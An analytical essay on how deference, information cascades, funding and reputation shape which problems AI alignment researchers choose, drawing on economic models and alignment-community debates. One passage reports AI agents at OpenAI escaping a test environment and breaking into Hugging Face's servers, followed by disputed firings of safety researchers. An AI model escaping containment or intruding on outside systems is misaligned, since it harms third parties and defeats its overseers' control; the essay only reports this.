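Kitcher's laboratory heads can do this because they have authority over a group and a personal reason to leave the crowded approach. Senior researchers in alignment more often influence newcomers by advising them one at a time. If twenty newcomers separately ask which approach is most promising, an honest adviser will answer "A" each time, and the field will end up in the first row of the table. To produce the better division, the adviser would have to send eight of them to B and explain that this is an assignment, and the eight would have to accept a less promising approach for the field's sake. Advisers would also need to know roughly how many people already work on each approach, which is easier to find out than whether the approach will work.

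### Letting some people defer and others explore

Some effective altruists have proposed that how much people defer should depend on their role. People who distribute money or staff need accurate beliefs, so they should defer readily to anyone who knows better. Explorers, who look for ideas the community has missed, should deliberately avoid adopting the same beliefs as everyone else, since it matters little whether they are right about things others have already got right. People whose forecasts others rely on should take care not to pass on borrowed opinions as their own, since that can start an information cascade.

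The proposal also bears on what researchers should tell each other. Suppose that two researchers each start by giving an approach odds of 1 to 6. They then see different, independent evidence, and one raises her odds to 2 to 1 while the other raises his to 1 to 2. If she partly defers to his conclusion, she lowers her estimate. But both sets of evidence favoured the approach. Hers multiplied the odds by twelve and his multiplied them by three, so together they should arrive at 6 to 1. They can discover this only by comparing their evidence and their starting points.

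This is probably the most useful of the compromises, because it does not depend on deciding whether a whole field should defer more or less. It is harder to carry out than it sounds, because people may not manage to keep their own conclusions separate from views they have adopted from others over many years. The proposal's author shares this doubt. It is also unclear who should explore. Newcomers are less attached to existing approaches, but if the MATS organisers are right, they are also the most likely to spend a year on an idea that others have already tried.

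Explorers also need funding, but under the proposal funders defer to experts, who may well think little of an explorer's idea. David Moss, who commented on Shlegeris's essay, had the impression that agreeing with senior effective altruists was close to essential for winning respect, jobs and grants in the movement. If that is also true of alignment, established researchers can explore much more easily than the newcomers they advise.

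## The case that following them narrows a field too early

Critics of deference often accept that a newcomer will choose better problems after listening to someone experienced. They worry that if most newcomers listen to the same few people, the field may settle on one approach too early (premature convergence). Its members may not notice, because nearly everyone they ask agrees with them.

### Too much technical research, too little persuasion

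In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen writes that Yudkowsky had several "founder effects" on the people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. One seems to have been that they put too much effort into technical research and too little into "social victory", by which he means convincing everyone not to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). He calls this a correlated failure, because many people made the same mistake at once after taking the same judgement from one person.

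Benson-Tilsen still considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject, but says deferring to him was a bad mistake. He does not think people could have stopped deferring altogether, but they could have been more open to approaches they did not want to work on or could not evaluate, and could have said when they were deferring. A newcomer who hears "I think X, mainly because Yudkowsky thinks X" can look up Yudkowsky's reasons, or check whether he actually thinks X.

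Wei Dai, another long-standing writer on AI risk, objected in the comments that Yudkowsky had made strategic mistakes that seemed obvious even at the time. Dai said Yudkowsky aimed for a technological solution without worrying enough that this would inspire others to try the same, and thought a small team could win a race to build AI while doing the extra work of making it safe. Dai also said Yudkowsky expected faster progress than the problems allowed, even on decision theory, and wrote so confidently that people deferred to him too much. Dai had argued against these positions in writing, and concluded that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have become an expert on such questions first.

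Benson-Tilsen answered that each of these questions would take at least a career to master, and that he could not have done that when he was "just a kid" starting out. He also complained that Dai had misread him as defending deference, when he had spent years telling dozens of newcomers to defer less. Dai then suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to strategic questions, but that people had wrongly trusted him on the choice between overall approaches. Benson-Tilsen agreed that people had deferred to Yudkowsky too much, but thought that skill at explaining the background was strong evidence of skill at choosing an approach.

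Dai's old objections show that somebody could see the problems at the time, but not that a typical newcomer could, since a newcomer who had read both men would still have had to decide which to believe. Dai's distinction between two skills is more practical because it lets people defer on fewer questions. Someone can accept Yudkowsky's account of why AI is dangerous and still look elsewhere for advice on what to do about it.

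It is harder to establish that Yudkowsky caused the shortage of persuasion, or that there was one. Benson-Tilsen says only that it "sort of seems" so, and people who liked mathematics and programming might have chosen technical work anyway. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* makes a similar complaint. Its author considers Yudkowsky's record of technological forecasts mixed at best, and would give his estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. In a comment on the piece, the author says that Yudkowsky's post arguing that people could only hope to "die with dignity" had few substantial arguments, and that he could not imagine anyone else having nearly as much impact with a similar post. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of Yudkowsky's name, but it is hypothetical.

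### "Genius worship" in interpretability

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has made a similar charge about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Neel Nanda, who leads such work at Google DeepMind, had announced a change of direction, partly because of disappointing results with sparse autoencoders (tools that break a network's internal activity into many candidate concepts). Hendrycks thanked him for saying so openly, then wrote that the community should reflect on its "genius worship culture", meaning its regard for Chris Olah, a pioneer of the approach and a co-founder of Anthropic. He thought the approach had dominated for years and the outcome was entirely foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of his own 2021 list of open safety problems.

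So many readers disagreed that Hendrycks added a note saying he was surprised and asking what they objected to. One commenter replied that in many fields a few people have far more impact than everyone else. This commenter argued that sociologists have refuted the idea that great individuals cause nearly all large changes, but not that they cause some. The commenter conceded that people can overrate geniuses and undervalue simple methods that work, but did not want the community to stop appreciating exceptional people while correcting this. Another commenter distinguished impact from fame, since people sometimes attach a name to a change that was going to happen anyway.

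The reply about exceptional people does not fully answer Hendrycks. If Olah's work is as valuable as his admirers believe, that is a good reason to fund Olah, but a much weaker reason for the hundredth newcomer to join the same line of research. Hendrycks's case also has gaps. He deserves some credit for publishing his priorities in advance, but they were rival priorities. He also offered no evidence that newcomers chose interpretability because they admired Olah rather than because they found it interesting or easy to start.

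### How sensible people can copy a mistake

Benson-Tilsen and Hendrycks both assume that intelligent people can agree on something that their combined evidence would not support. In 1992, economists published two models of how this can happen even if nobody is foolish or wants to conform.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51 per cent chance that A is better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. People can see what those before them chose, but not their tips. Suppose that 99 of the tips favour B, but the one person with a tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's tip for B cancels out the tip she must have had, so he falls back on the initial odds and also goes to A. He would have gone there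 whatever his tip, so the third person learns nothing from his choice. The third person is therefore in the same position as the second, and so is everyone after that. All 100 people eat at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

Banerjee mentions that academics who choose a "hot" topic may behave this way. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) called this process an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a cascade is almost certain to start if enough people choose one after another.

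The same thing can happen when researchers choose in turn between approaches A and B. Suppose the two approaches are equally likely to be better at the start, each researcher's own evidence is right 70 per cent of the time, and anyone undecided follows their own evidence. Each piece of evidence for A then multiplies the odds that A is better by 7/3, and each piece against A divides them by 7/3.

| Earlier choices | Researcher's own evidence | Odds that A is better | Choice |
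|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 2.3 to 1 | A |
| A | A | 5.4 to 1 | A |
| A | B | 1 to 1 | B |
| A, A | B | 2.3 to 1 | A |
| A, A, A | B | 2.3 to 1 | A |

The first two researchers act on their own evidence, so the third can work out what they found. If they both chose A, the third chooses A whatever her own evidence is, and the cascade has begun. The fourth researcher learns nothing from the third's choice, which is why the odds in the last two rows are the same. If the first two disagreed, their evidence cancels out and the third researcher is in the same position as the first.

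Any such pair of researchers agrees on the better approach with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and on the worse one with probability 0.3² = 0.09. Otherwise, the next pair starts again. When a cascade forms, the chance that it is wrong is therefore:

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 16 per cent

On average, the cascade starts after fewer than four researchers have chosen, and after that nobody's own evidence affects their choice. If 101 researchers had each reported their own evidence and taken a majority vote, they would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 times. The cascade's error rate depends on what undecided people do. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that they toss a coin, which makes their choices less informative, and a cascade is then wrong about 25 per cent of the time.

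### Why a respected leader can make it worse

Suppose the first researcher in line is a respected leader who is right 75 per cent of the time, while everyone else is still right 70 per cent of the time. If the second researcher's evidence conflicts with the leader's choice, she now follows him instead of being undecided, because he is more likely to be right. The cascade therefore begins at once. It is wrong whenever he is, which is 25 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent without a leader. The leader would have to be right about 84 per cent of the time for later researchers to do as well as they did without him.

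Bikhchandani and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the first person is slightly better informed than the others, everyone from the third person on is worse off than if he were slightly less informed. The second researcher is sensible to follow the leader, because doing so raises her chance of being right from 70 to 75 per cent. But it also hides her evidence from everyone who chooses after her, a harm that Banerjee calls the "herd externality". The group would learn more if its best-informed members chose last, but Bikhchandani and colleagues find it hard to see how that order would arise by itself, because those members have the least reason to wait.

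These figures assume that the leader deserves his reputation. If people believe he is right 75 per cent of the time but the true figure is only 60, they will all still follow him and be wrong 40 per cent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect scientists' adoption of a theory to depend on the reputation of its early advocates, since even physicists cannot examine the evidence for every major theory.

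### One opinion, counted many times

People in these models know that followers, like those of Goldman's guru, add no evidence, but a real newcomer usually cannot tell who is copying whom. If she meets ten researchers who all work on A and treats each choice as separate evidence, she will raise 7/3 to the tenth power and get odds of about 4,800 to 1 instead of 5.4 to 1.

A newcomer who consults six experts will come away far too confident if the experts took their views from each other. Benson-Tilsen, who has mentored many newcomers, including at MIRI and MATS, writes in *Tools for deferring gracefully* that he has seen a lot of them go around workshops asking established experts what is important and what they should work on. He describes this as downloading a consensus to defer to, and says he never really worked out how to make the newcomers see that they were doing it.

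The more prominent a researcher is, the more of the people a newcomer meets will have heard the same view from that researcher. A view repeated that often can lose its connection to whoever first argued for it. Benson-Tilsen suspects that something like this has happened with forecasts of AGI. He wrote in 2025 that most resources for reducing existential risk were allocated on the presumption that AGI was less than a decade away, and that there was less consensus on this than it seemed. The forecast may be right, but he complains that people state it without saying whose reasoning they rely on, so he does not know whose argument to criticise.

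Benson-Tilsen suggests that people report their independent impression alongside any estimate they have adjusted for others' opinions. A commenter on his earlier post worried that people could say "I'm deferring" to avoid argument, and proposed that they say where their belief came from and then give the best argument they know for it. Benson-Tilsen agreed with this proposal, which would let listeners test the argument without mistaking it for the speaker's reason for believing the conclusion.

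### Where research differs from the model

Unlike the people in Banerjee's line, researchers publish their arguments and results. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares people who see only each other's choices with people who also see each other's evidence. The second group eventually settles on the right choice, and researchers should resemble that group more. But the reasons researchers give may not be their actual reasons, as Benson-Tilsen's explanation of his work on decision theory showed. The evidence may also never be gathered. The same survey reports that cascades become more likely when people can choose whether to spend resources on evidence of their own, and a newcomer who expects to follow a senior researcher anyway has little reason to spend three months investigating the alternatives.

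Researchers also have more than two options and can divide their time among them. This can help, because a researcher who spends one day a week on approach B reveals some doubt about A that an all-or-nothing choice would hide. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result that people generally converge on the right action when they can choose from a continuous range. However, having many options can also make herding more harmful. In Banerjee's full model, people choose from infinitely many options, of which only one is worth anything. Somebody in a large enough population would find it if people could not see each other's choices. When they can, the chance that nobody ever tries it does not shrink to zero as the population grows. This is closer to what critics fear in alignment, where nobody knows whether the right approach is among those that researchers are already trying.

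Scientists can gain by avoiding the crowd, because competition for credit leaves them less to gain from joining a crowded research programme. Michael Strevens argues that the priority rule therefore spreads scientists across programmes, and his *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) examines how it can fail. Herding, in his sense, is when one programme has far more researchers than would be best. He argues that if scientists are biased towards one programme to begin with, competition for credit can reduce the excess without removing it.

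Kitcher's model of scientists competing for a prize illustrates how much such a brake might help. In the earlier example, twenty researchers choose between approach A, which has a 60 per cent chance of being viable, and approach B, which has a 40 per cent chance. Suppose a famous advocate persuades them all that the chances are 70 and 30 per cent. If each joins the approach that seems more promising, nobody works on B, and the chance that at least one approach succeeds is 59 per cent. If they compete for the prize, sixteen choose A and four choose B, and the chance of success is 68 per cent, close to the 70 per cent they would reach with accurate beliefs. But if the advocate persuades them that the chances are 80 and 20 per cent, only one competitor chooses B, and the chance of success falls to 62 per cent.

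Competition for credit therefore protects a field fairly well against a mild shared bias but poorly against a strong one. It probably protects alignment less, since established researchers' opinions largely determine credit there. Weisberg (2013), in *Modeling herding behavior and its risks*, found that communities also herd when their members are reluctant to take research risks, and that rewarding risk brought a small but significant improvement. Sharing credit equally would not necessarily help, because in the model in *Mechanisms for misallocating scientific credit*, researchers who do so generally spread themselves badly across projects, and some unequal ways of awarding credit work better.

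### What breaks a cascade

The most important difference is that research produces new evidence, and in theory a little of it can break a cascade. Suppose that two researchers chose A and a thousand more followed. Someone then publishes a result against A that is as reliable as one researcher's evidence. The odds favouring A drop from 5.4 to 1 to 2.3 to 1. If the next researcher's own evidence favours B, she is undecided, so she follows that evidence and her choice is informative again. The thousand followers make no difference because their choices added no evidence.

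Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much occasional public evidence helps when each person's own evidence is right 75 per cent of the time. With no public evidence, the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade, where people copy the right choice regardless of their own evidence, 81 per cent of the time. This rises to 86 per cent with an average of one public result per 1,000 people, and to 98 per cent with ten. In a field where 200 people a year choose a topic, ten results per 1,000 choices would mean one every six months. Each result would have to be evidence about whether the approach works, and alignment researchers seldom get such evidence about systems far more capable than today's.

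A strong reputation makes a cascade harder to break. If people believe that a leader is right 95 per cent of the time, the odds start at 19 to 1, and a researcher whose own evidence contradicts the leader will act on that evidence only after three contrary public results. If such results appear every two years, that takes six years. The newcomer who counted ten followers as ten separate pieces of evidence would need ten contrary results to return to even odds. Dai's published objections to Yudkowsky were public evidence of a sort, but people went on deferring, perhaps because they gave Dai's opinion little weight or because Yudkowsky's arguments convinced them.

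Tonsillectomy may be an example of a cascade that lasted for decades. Doctors removed the tonsils of millions of children, mostly without need, and no controlled studies supported the practice when it spread. In England in 1938, regional rates ranged from half the national rate to three times it, and the only explanation anyone could find was a difference in medical opinion. Bikhchandani and colleagues say that this fits their model, though it does not prove that doctors were copying each other. A doctor who operated could not see how the same child would have fared without surgery, so ordinary practice did little to correct the mistake.

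A field notices much sooner when it has adopted a bad approach than when it has rejected a good one. When many people adopt an approach that does not work, they produce the evidence against it, as interpretability researchers did with sparse autoencoders. Hardly anyone works on a rejected approach, so little new evidence about it appears. If Benson-Tilsen is right that people neglected persuasion, that mistake would have taken longer to discover than an excess of interpretability research, because nobody could see whether a large campaign worked until somebody ran one.

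Hiring can make a mistake last even longer. *Beetles* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2017) models a science in which tenured scientists decide whom to promote and somewhat favour candidates who share their beliefs. In a later version of the model, scientists without this bias always reach the truth eventually, even without experiments to test their theories. With the bias, a science without such experiments may never reach it, because people who doubt the dominant theory are less likely to get tenure and be able to promote others.

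## The case that funding, employers and ease of work matter more

Researchers can crowd onto the same few problems even if nobody cares what anyone else believes. They need someone to pay them, and after six months or a year they need results to show. If only some problems offer both, most researchers will end up working on those. People who explain the field this way can accept that AI alignment has revered figures, but they think researchers would have bunched together without them.

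### Easy problems keep their researchers

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made this argument in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024). He retells the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where the light is. He thinks most alignment researchers do the same, working on easy problems rather than on those that might decide whether humanity survives. He assumes this "streetlighting" happens and tries to explain why.

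His main explanation involves two imaginary newcomers with computer science degrees, who each spend a few months on a project through MATS or a small grant. Alice looks for a way to get an AI to reveal what it knows. She learns why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. He produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work makes humanity safer.

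Some invented numbers illustrate how fast this could change a field. Suppose 100 newcomers divide evenly between hard and easy problems. At each round of grants, 80 per cent of those on easy problems have enough results to continue, against 40 per cent of those on hard ones. After three rounds, about 26 people are still working on easy problems and three on hard ones, even though nobody has copied anyone else. The survivors then become mentors, and newcomers who defer to them are deferring to people selected through grants.

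Wentworth accepts that the easy problems may also be the right ones. But researchers would end up working on them either way, so the number of people working on a problem is weak evidence of its importance.

He also describes how a company might choose its experts. A chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) but needs a safety strategy, so he consults two prominent thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer's view of AI rules out racing, but Paul's, read generously, sometimes permits it, so Sam adopts a version of Paul's. (The names clearly refer to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI.) Sam's employees might then sincerely defer to Paul, but only because his views suited the company. Anyone who asked for their reasons would hear about Paul and miss the commercial interest behind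 their deference.

Wentworth does not think selection explains everything. He imagines a third newcomer, Carol, who realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to manage without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. He thinks people like Carol usually don't ask whether the easier work helps, because their friends act as if it does. This part of his account is closer to deference, though to a social circle rather than a leader.

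A hostile reviewer of the post replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible, because researchers should prioritize problems they can make progress on. The reviewer also repeated a point by Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway. Another critic compared Wentworth to the older language researchers who wrongly insisted that neural networks were missing the true essence of language. The work they dismissed led to today's language models. But people could see language models improving year by year, whereas alignment has no comparable measure of progress.

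Some of Wentworth's critics accept parts of the mechanism. The hostile reviewer agreed that people at AI companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy. A commenter who defended MATS wanted some participants to have one or two years of funding to explore, without six-month grant deadlines. Wentworth's account of selection is therefore plausible. But he doesn't count who stayed, who left and what they had been working on, so it is unclear how much of the crowding selection explains.

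### How alignment research came to serve AI companies

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, attributes more influence to employers. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that alignment researchers did much of the work that made commercial chatbots possible, and that they had a safety argument for each step.

At OpenAI, Christiano and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They saw it as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Dario Amodei, who now leads Anthropic, pushed for larger language models, partly because he thought safety researchers needed stronger models to study. John Schulman argued that a model that could look things up online would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined his project. ChatGPT grew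 out of that project and used RLHF. Researchers did similar work at DeepMind and at Anthropic, whose first paper described training a helpful assistant as a direct way to work on alignment. According to Ngo, these researchers mostly never moved on to the more ambitious supervision methods they had planned.

Ngo says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He objects that people could defend almost any project as slightly better for safety than the alternative, and that hardly anyone, himself included, would publicly challenge a powerful person who did so. In 2022 or 2023 he heard Altman argue that faster progress towards AGI would help use up spare computing power that might otherwise allow a sudden, dangerous jump later. Ngo says he flinched from doubting this until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add computing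 power. He also found that he had once downvoted a post critical of AI companies, probably because he feared the field would alienate OpenAI.

Part of this history is about employers' power. A researcher who doubts her company's plan but says nothing is yielding to that power. A former DeepMind communications employee recalled in a comment that, from 2018, staff guided researchers to call existential risk science-fiction alarmism when asked about it. Relaxing the rule took months of internal lobbying, and the resistance came from middle managers rather than from the top.

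Other parts of Ngo's account concern belief. He quotes Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* on how DeepMind came to take language models seriously. Its leaders had doubted that a system could learn enough from text alone. Geoffrey Irving then arrived from OpenAI and persuaded them, partly through his arguments and partly because he knew what the rival company could do. To the extent that colleagues took his word for it, this was epistemic deference, and it changed the direction of a large laboratory. Ngo also says that people deferred to Christiano on OpenAI's strategy, taking his accurate forecasts about AI as evidence that it was sound, though the forecasts did not settle that question.

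Power can also change what people believe. Jan Kulveit, who works with the ACS research group in Prague, wrote in reply that people's beliefs usually shift until the rewarding option seems harmless or even helpful, and that they seldom decide to do harm for money. If he is right, researchers who chose problems because of money will sincerely give other reasons, so interviews will make funding look less important than it is.

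Kulveit also gave an example of what happens to people who resist. In early 2023, his group had ideas for making language models more capable, but did not publish them and worked on theory instead. He wrote that nobody gives credit for such restraint, and that for the next few years the group had trouble keeping people and raising money. It has grown since 2026. He cannot know that pursuing the ideas would have been easier, but his account fits Wentworth's selection model.

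### Objections to Ngo's history

Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to supervise very capable AI, disputes Ngo's account. He said he would have made many of Christiano's choices himself, for scientific reasons. Researchers have to study a simple method such as RLHF before a more complicated one such as debate. Otherwise, if debate seems to work, they cannot tell whether the debate helped or the human ratings alone produced the result. Marks also said that Anthropic's leaders have generally responded to good arguments from safety staff. But he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his work makes models more valuable commercially and he would have to argue with colleagues to publish it.

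A commenter, Lukas, asked Ngo how he could tell self-deception from an honest judgement that turned out badly. One way would be to show that any fair assessment at the time would have found more harm than benefit. Ngo said he could not show this, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. He pointed instead to how one-sided the arguments were, and to how little people changed their minds after ChatGPT set off a rush of investment. Another commenter thought honest disagreement explained more than Ngo allowed. Someone who expects AI systems to do most alignment research themselves, for instance, has reason to worry less about making them more capable.

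Some of the facts also fit Ngo's account poorly. Christiano left OpenAI for a small organisation that does theoretical work, a strange move for someone seeking money or prestige. Ngo replied that these rewards diminish after a few years at a company, so departures are no surprise. But if both staying and leaving fit the theory, neither is evidence for it. Yudkowsky, who had no job at OpenAI to protect, praised one of its early papers on human feedback because the researchers had measured where their method failed. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet. He also withdrew a claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper, after a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had delayed it for about six months.

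Ngo makes a good case that researchers at three companies did commercially useful work and called it alignment. He has much less evidence about why they did it. His most direct evidence is his own admission that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. But he believes most people who joined earlier cared less about prestige than he did.

One reader thought AI safety's problem was closer to deference. Nobody is in charge of the field, the reader argued, so junior people copy whatever the highest-status researchers are doing. The reader's example was AI control, the study of safeguards meant to prevent a catastrophe even if an AI tries to cause one. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, worked on control for reasons specific to its situation, and the reader thought many juniors who followed did not understand those reasons and largely wasted their time. But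 the reader also blamed small grants and training programmes, which had newcomers running experiments by the third day when they might have done better to read and think for six weeks. If this is right, newcomers followed others in choosing a topic, and the funding left them no time to check whether they should have deferred.

### What companies ask for and what they punish

Companies also say openly what they would like others to study. In 2025, Anthropic's alignment team published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of suggestions for outside researchers. Team members each described problems they thought important, and the team sorted them into categories. These include measuring what AI systems can do and how well aligned they are, understanding their reasoning, monitoring them for harmful behaviour, and supervising systems that are smarter than people.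 Anthropic calls the list a "tasting menu" and says it is neither comprehensive nor an offer of support.

Anthropic's list of research topics started from the question of which research AI developers would find useful for making their future systems safe. That is a reasonable question for a developer, but it leaves little room for work that developers would not use, such as research into how governments could stop them. The list comes with no money, but a newcomer might still choose a topic from it in the hope of a job at Anthropic rather than out of deference to its judgement. One could tell these motives apart by comparing the topics chosen by newcomers who want to work there with those chosen by newcomers who have ruled it out.

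Employers can also discourage work on a problem, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 may be an example. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI later dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

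The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

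OpenAI has not published the details that would settle who is right, but the dismissals could affect the choice of problems either way. Employees who cannot tell where the three went wrong may decide that any project involving outside evaluators is risky, even if they still think such projects are important. That would be an effect of their employer's power alone. So far there is no evidence that anyone has changed topic because of the dismissals.

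### How much money it takes to move a scientist

If researchers mostly follow funding, it should be possible to pay them to change topic. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, sometimes invites applications on a particular topic. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used these invitations to estimate how much scientists wanted in return for moving away from their existing work.

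Myers's data covered 2002 to 2009. According to ACSH, an American science advocacy group, he measured the distance between a scientist and a topic by comparing the wording of the scientist's published abstracts with the stated aims of the invitation. Scientists were much more likely to apply when the topic was close to their existing work. They were also more likely to apply when more money was available, so Myers could estimate how much extra money would make up for a given distance. His model accounted for scientists considering who else would apply when making their decision.

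Getting scientists to change topics was expensive. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced the abstract of an earlier version in *The elasticity of science* (2018). According to that abstract, moving a scientist by one standard deviation required four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year, which implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year. Myers describes this change in topic as small. He also found that targeted funding may still be worthwhile, because the scientists who pursued these grants were more productive.

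These figures count against the simplest version of the funding view, in which researchers go wherever the money is. They also make it doubtful that a famous colleague's recommendation alone would move many established scientists very far. Hill, Yin and colleagues examined millions of papers and patents and found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had, which is a good reason to stay put.

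Newcomers have much less to give up, so a grant or a piece of advice should influence them more. Funders can also change what a field studies without persuading anyone to switch, by supporting people who already work on the topic they favour and letting other grants run out. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham and three colleagues, 2024) examines staff on NIH grants that were renewed at least 30 days late and finds that research loses talent during these gaps. If short gaps have this effect, permanently ending a topic's funding should drive many people away from it, even if its leading researcher stays.

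### Predictions that separate money from deference

A topic usually gains funding and a prominent champion together, so the best evidence on which matters more comes from topics that lose one and keep the other.

| What newcomers mainly follow | Funding ends, champion stays | Champion leaves, funding stays |
|---|---|---|
| Money and jobs | Few enter the topic, whatever the champion recommends | They keep entering at about the same rate |
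| The champion's judgement | They still want to enter, and look for other support | They lose interest, and jobs become hard to fill |
| Ease of getting results | They still enter if the work is cheap | They keep entering until the easy results run out |

The total number of researchers on a topic is a poor test of whether deference or funding keeps them there. Established researchers may stay because switching topics is difficult, and newcomers who admire the topic's champion still need an income. A better test would follow newcomers whose funding does not depend on their topic, such as holders of open-ended fellowships. If they leave when other people's grants for the topic end, they may be thinking about their next job. Deference is the more likely explanation if they leave when the champion does, unless the champion left because of new evidence that they had also seen.

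Many newcomers may enter a topic only if it has both funding and a prominent researcher who recommends it. Suppose 20 people enter a topic each year, and 15 of them would have stayed out without the funding and 15 without the recommendation. These groups add up to 30, so at least ten people must be in both. Those people needed both the funding and the recommendation, so neither alone explains their choice.

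A funder may drop a topic because the prominent researcher who championed it has lost faith in it, or that researcher may leave because grants are shrinking. Data on AI safety funding and research attention can therefore show whether the two rise and fall together, but not which caused the other to change. Cause and effect are easier to separate when a donor loses a fortune for reasons unrelated to the research, or when illness forces a leading researcher out of a field whose grants continue.

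## Whether a famous name changes what other researchers read, accept and study

One way to test the effect of a famous name is to remove it from a paper, which is easier than removing a leading researcher from a field. If people then treat the paper differently, the name must have mattered. Lord Rayleigh, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1904, once had his name accidentally left off a manuscript. A committee rejected it as the work of an eccentric, then found merit in it after learning who had written it. The sociologist Robert Merton told this story in a 1968 article on the Matthew effect, the tendency of already recognised researchers to get more credit than others for similar work.

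A famous name could affect whether other researchers read a paper, whether reviewers accept it, and whether anyone changes what they study because of it. Only the last is a change in problem choice, since a researcher can read a famous colleague's paper closely, recommend it for publication and keep working on her own topic.

### What researchers read

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is a voluntary organisation that writes technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a proposal, and in the early 2000s about 80 new or revised ones arrived each week, averaging 23 pages. The IETF announced each one by email. The clerks who typed these emails sometimes replaced authors' names with "et al." when they were busy, usually just before a meeting, so whether a name was left out had little to do with whose it was.

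Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, used this habit to repeat Rayleigh's accident on a large scale. They examined 3,719 proposals that individuals submitted between 2000 and 2003, and counted an author as high-status if he or she had ever chaired an IETF working group, a job somewhat like editing a journal. Their simplest estimates imply these publication rates:

| Authors | Name shown in the email | Name hidden |
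|---|---|---|
| Include a working-group chair | 15.5% | 3.9% |
| Do not include a chair | 5.5% | 0.5% |

Everyone's proposals were published less often when the email hid their names, probably because proposals sent in during a rush got less attention. The drop was larger for chairs, whose advantage was 10 percentage points when the email showed their names and 3.4 points when it did not. The name therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the advantage. The published version of the study, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), puts the share at up to three-quarters.

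Anyone who opened a proposal could see all its authors on the front page, so the names in the email probably affected which proposals people opened. When the email hid a chair's name, IETF members also discussed the proposal on fewer mailing lists. Among 1,326 proposals that working groups had already taken on, hiding a chair's name made no difference to whether they were published. About 47 per cent of these were published, and people had reason to read them whoever the authors were.

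The main result depends on few cases. Only 127 of the individual proposals had a chair's name hidden. The estimates imply that about five of these were published, and that about 13 would have been if the name had no effect. Simcoe and Waguespack found much the same pattern when they measured status by an author's past IETF publications, which makes the result more credible but also suggests that readers were responding partly to a record of good work. Patents cited the chairs' published proposals about as often as other people's, and Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively conclude that the IETF did not hold chairs to a lower standard.

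A prize also helps separate the effect of a scientist's name from that of the work, because it makes the scientist more famous without changing the papers already in print. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, studied 424 life scientists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a major honour in American biomedicine. They paired 3,636 papers that these scientists had published before their appointment with papers by winners of early-career prizes. The two papers in each pair came out in the same journal and year, and had received almost the same number of citations up to the appointment.

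Overall, the appointment raised citations only slightly and briefly. The gain was clearest for papers published in the year before it, which received 24 more citations over the next ten years than their matched papers, which averaged 68. That would move a typical paper from the 72nd percentile of citations to the 81st. Papers published two or more years before the appointment showed no clear gain.

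When Azoulay and colleagues compared papers that the two groups wrote after the appointment, matching the scientists but not the journals, the new investigators had a lasting lead. That lead shrank by more than a third when they compared only papers from the same journal. So some of the apparent effect of a famous name is due to better work, which the institute's money may have helped to produce.

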